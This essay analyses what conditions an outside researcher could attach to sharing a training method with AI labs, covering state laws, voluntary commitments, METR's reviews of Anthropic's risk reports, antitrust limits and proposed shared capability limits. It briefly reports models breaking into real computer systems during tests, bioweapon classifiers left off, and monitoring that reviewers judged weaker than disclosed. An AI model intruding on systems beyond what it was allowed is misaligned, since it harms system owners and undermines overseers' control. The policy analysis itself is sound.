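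| Delay a model | Revenue and ground lost to rivals | Easy for a public release, hard for use inside the lab | No requirement |

The most promising request is for the lab to publish a safety method. The lab has already paid to develop the method, and outsiders can see at once whether the lab has published it. The student should also ask for code and test results, because the lab could otherwise publish a description too vague to use.

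### Requests that the law has overtaken

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

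A condition does good only to the extent that it changes what the lab does. If the student trades the training method for a promise to report incidents that California already requires the lab to report, the public gains almost nothing from the promise and still bears any harm the method causes.

Such a request can still bring the benefit sooner. A lab that admitted independent auditors in January 2027 would do so a year before Illinois required it. A private agreement could also outlast state laws if Congress overrode them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz discussed a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. He thought it would override so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

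The state penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour. A researcher who might have more ideas to offer could add to the penalty by refusing to deal with a lab that broke the law.

The student could also ask the lab to write a new promise into its published framework. Under California's law, the state's attorney general could then take action if the lab broke it. However, the lab chooses which promises to include, and it can amend the framework as long as it publishes its reasons. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised Anthropic for supplementing its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed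 the flexibility.

### How labs have kept their promises

In 2023, leading AI companies began making eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. Companies did worst on securing their models' weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

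These scores measure what companies disclose, which is not quite the same as whether they keep their promises. A company scores zero if it guards its weights well but says nothing about it, and could score well by describing a safeguard that doesn't work. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies on 33 indicators of safety practice. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control. This panel also relied largely on what companies had made public.

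An incident at Anthropic shows what such studies can miss. The company uses *classifiers*, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on those contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself in its August 2026 risk report. A researcher who had given the company an idea in exchange for that safeguard could not have known for more than a year that it was incomplete.

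Labs also withdraw promises openly. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, committed the company to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. The third version dropped the commitment to do so unilaterally, as Calvin pointed out. Amodei defended this change too as necessary for flexibility, and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including strict biological safeguards and support for SB 53. Both men have a point, because a lab can make real sacrifices of its own choosing and still abandon the promise that would require the largest one. An outsider who asks a lab to promise a future pause is therefore asking for the kind of promise it is most likely to withdraw.

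### What METR could verify at Anthropic

METR's staff have been among the outsiders best placed to check a lab's claims. When they first reviewed an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, the company gave them both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions.

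They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and thought the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that it had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

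That autumn, METR ran a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, to answer one question at one company. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

The study exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. The public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, so nobody could have spotted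 the problem without the private report.

METR's access still had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Because of Anthropic's extensive redactions, METR could describe much of the evidence only in general terms, and readers had to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as a way to protect trade secrets and avoid helping competitors speed up. People who want outside researchers to withhold capability-relevant insights can hardly object to that second reason, but such redactions mean the public often can't see the most useful evidence about a lab.

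Outside review can change what a lab does even before the reviewer reports. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 records that found three cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems during tests. While gathering records to share with METR in August, staff noticed a set they had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. METR's reviews have also led to revisions. After criticising part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) issued an updated review in May and expected the company to change the public version accordingly.

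A promise tied to a threshold is harder to check, because the lab usually measures its own progress and can revise the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a threshold for automated AI research that was updated after the previous report. The new threshold applies if AI has doubled the pace of progress or the company expects it to. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought METR's findings showed it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If the student had made sharing conditional on a safeguard that applied above the threshold, the student and the lab could have argued for months about whether the safeguard was due.

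In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what the others did. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from 15 October, six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Gyges (2026) had already dismissed the idea in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considering METR too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and noting that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

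Because a lab could revoke an evaluator's access, a researcher could ask it to sign a contract that guarantees access for several years and gives up the veto. Anthropic's existing arrangement suggests that at least one lab can accept such terms, and if the lab broke the contract, the evaluator could say so publicly. The researcher could leave the checking to METR, which announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in six months. But evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

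### Restricting an idea to safety work

Researchers who worry that a finding could advance capabilities may want to share it only with a lab's safety team. A lab has little reason to accept that condition, and if it did, it would have a strong financial reason to break it. The student's method was worth $50 million to a lab that could use it on commercial models. If the lab could use it only on experimental models for safety research, which might cost $5 million to train, the method would be worth $1 million. A lab that agreed to this limit would gain another $49 million by breaking its promise.

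Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a lab had used the student's method. An ordinary model develops the same pattern that the method puts in by hand, so the two finished models could look alike. An evaluator would have to read the training code and know the method in order to recognise it, so one more person could leak it.

Even proof that the lab was using the method would not show that it had broken its promise, because its engineers might have found the method themselves. Suppose the student thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the lab will break its promise, and assumes that if it does, it will use the method within a year. If the lab's engineers had an 86 percent chance of finding the method independently in that time, discovering it in use should raise the student's estimate of a breach only to 23 percent (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.86)). For a deep idea that the engineers had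 only a 28 percent chance of finding, the estimate would rise to 47 percent, which is still too low to justify accusing a company in public.

People also carry ideas between teams. A safety researcher who knows the method may move to the group that trains the next model, or to another company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, which does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Confidentiality agreements remain valid there, but a former employee can use an idea without revealing where it came from. A contract about a secret binds only those who sign it, whereas the patents behind the Broad Institute's licences also apply to people who signed nothing.

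A lab's own staff are best placed to notice if it breaks a promise to use an insight only for safety. A researcher who insists on that promise should therefore ask the lab to announce it to everyone who trains models, and to let them report a breach to a named outsider. The promise is also more realistic for a tool used mainly for safety, such as a deception detector, because the lab gives up less by keeping it.

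### Racing and delay

A condition that slows a careful lab may help a careless competitor. Leaders of AI companies often make a similar argument about their own conduct, saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others would. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether this argument justifies building superintelligence, but he is confident that anyone who takes on that task has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances. Amodei, in his reply to Calvin, defended Anthropic's position at the front of the race by saying that a company's example does far more to raise the whole industry's standards if the company is among the leaders.

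The student can work out how much delay a lab would accept. The method would put the lab ahead by about 35 days. A lab that cares only about speed would accept a delay only up to the time it expects to gain by complying, which is (s − t)(1 − r) × 35 days in the earlier notation. That is about two days if the student refuses alone and 13 days if the other three holders refuse too. Both figures halve if AI progress has become twice as fast.

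The same formula gives how much the bargain is expected to speed the lab up. At best, the delay cancels the speed-up. A researcher therefore can't slow AI down by trading faster training for a later release, unless the lab misjudges the idea or values it for another reason, such as lower costs. The student would do better to ask for something that doesn't delay the lab.

If a condition does slow a lab down, the researcher can offer the same terms to several labs at once. The labs that accept then don't fall behind each other, and a lab that refuses may fall behind all of them. But each lab gains less from an idea that its competitors also have, and more labs end up with the idea. If a careless lab refuses, the researcher has to decide whether to withhold the idea from that lab alone, which may help the careful labs, or withdraw the offer from everyone.

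### When coordination may break antitrust law

Under US antitrust law, courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm to competition. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers an agreement among labs to stop developing certain models whenever one of them finds a dangerous capability. This might be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, which the law was written to prevent.

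OpenAI's charter raises a similar difficulty. It commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting a careful project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. A company can generally decide on its own to stop competing, but assistance would presumably need the other project's consent, and Felstead thinks the arrangement could then count as an illegal agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, possibly because they feared regulators would look harder at work on unreleased ones.

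An outsider who makes the same offer to several labs could create this problem for them. In the 1930s the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent identical demands to eight film distributors, and each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely complied. Although the government had no direct evidence of an agreement among them, in 1939 the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had conspired, because each knew that the plan depended on the others. A researcher who tells five labs that each must delay its next model, and that the deal holds only if all five accept, would risk a similar finding against them. Asking each lab separately to publish a safety method would be safer, because the request doesn't limit what the labs sell and each can decide alone.

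Researchers who act jointly should also get legal advice. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C. who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Researchers who ask for safer conduct have a better defence than people who ask for money, but asking for payment as well would weaken it.

Felstead thinks the government could remove much of the uncertainty. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they could issue new ones that cover safety research. Labs can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. An existing law softens the antitrust rules for joint research but excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to protect a pause. Congress could limit the exception to specific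 dangers and a fixed period. Felstead worries that labs may avoid even lawful cooperation while the rules are unclear. A lab could also use that uncertainty as an excuse for not cooperating.

### Limits that labs propose to one another

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that the limits would change over time, and that a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

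Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, which records how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_N to the N words that actually come next in a text, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity is an obvious candidate for a shared limit because it is easy to calculate and has improved steadily as labs have used more computation. It measures how well a model predicts the next word, and better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words.

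Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A model can become much better at writing software this way without becoming better at predicting the next word, so a lab could stay within the limit and still build a far more capable system.

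This exchange suggests that labs are more willing to discuss a burdensome limit when it would also bind their competitors. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause but engaged with a shared limit within four days. Neither lab has given up anything yet, though, and talking about limits is easy. A limit on what competitors may build also looks much like the coordinated pause that Felstead thinks could break antitrust law.

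A working limit would change the student's decision, because sharing a cheaper training method would do less harm than in an unrestricted race. The method would help labs reach the limit sooner, but they could not pass it without showing that their safeguards were adequate. This would hold only if the limit covered every developer capable of reaching it and was based on the abilities that matter.

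### People with more leverage

Some critics would tell the student not to bargain, because employees, funders, customers and legislators can demand much more from a lab. The student's leverage in the lone refusal was about $3.1 million. Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, so a supplier that threatened to withdraw even a small part of that would have thousands of times the student's leverage.

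Employees have influenced their companies' decisions before. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he was back within five days. Employees can also see whether their company keeps its promises, which outsiders usually can't.

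But these groups don't always want safer conduct. OpenAI's staff overruled the board responsible for holding the company to its mission. Investors want a return, and some customers want fewer restrictions. Amodei lists Anthropic's clash with the US Department of War, a potential customer, among the ways the company has suffered for its principles. The student has far less influence than these groups but can choose what to use it for.

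Legislators are the most likely to have more leverage over labs than researchers do. A law can bind every lab in a state's market, so a careful lab doesn't fall behind a careless one by obeying, and the labs don't have to agree among themselves. Nor does the public have to give the labs a cheaper way to train models in return. However, laws are slow, and legislators depend on outsiders to explain what is happening inside companies. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony in September about incidents involving AI agents. Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants legislators to read METR's full study. A subpoena could obtain the evidence that METR saw but could not publish.
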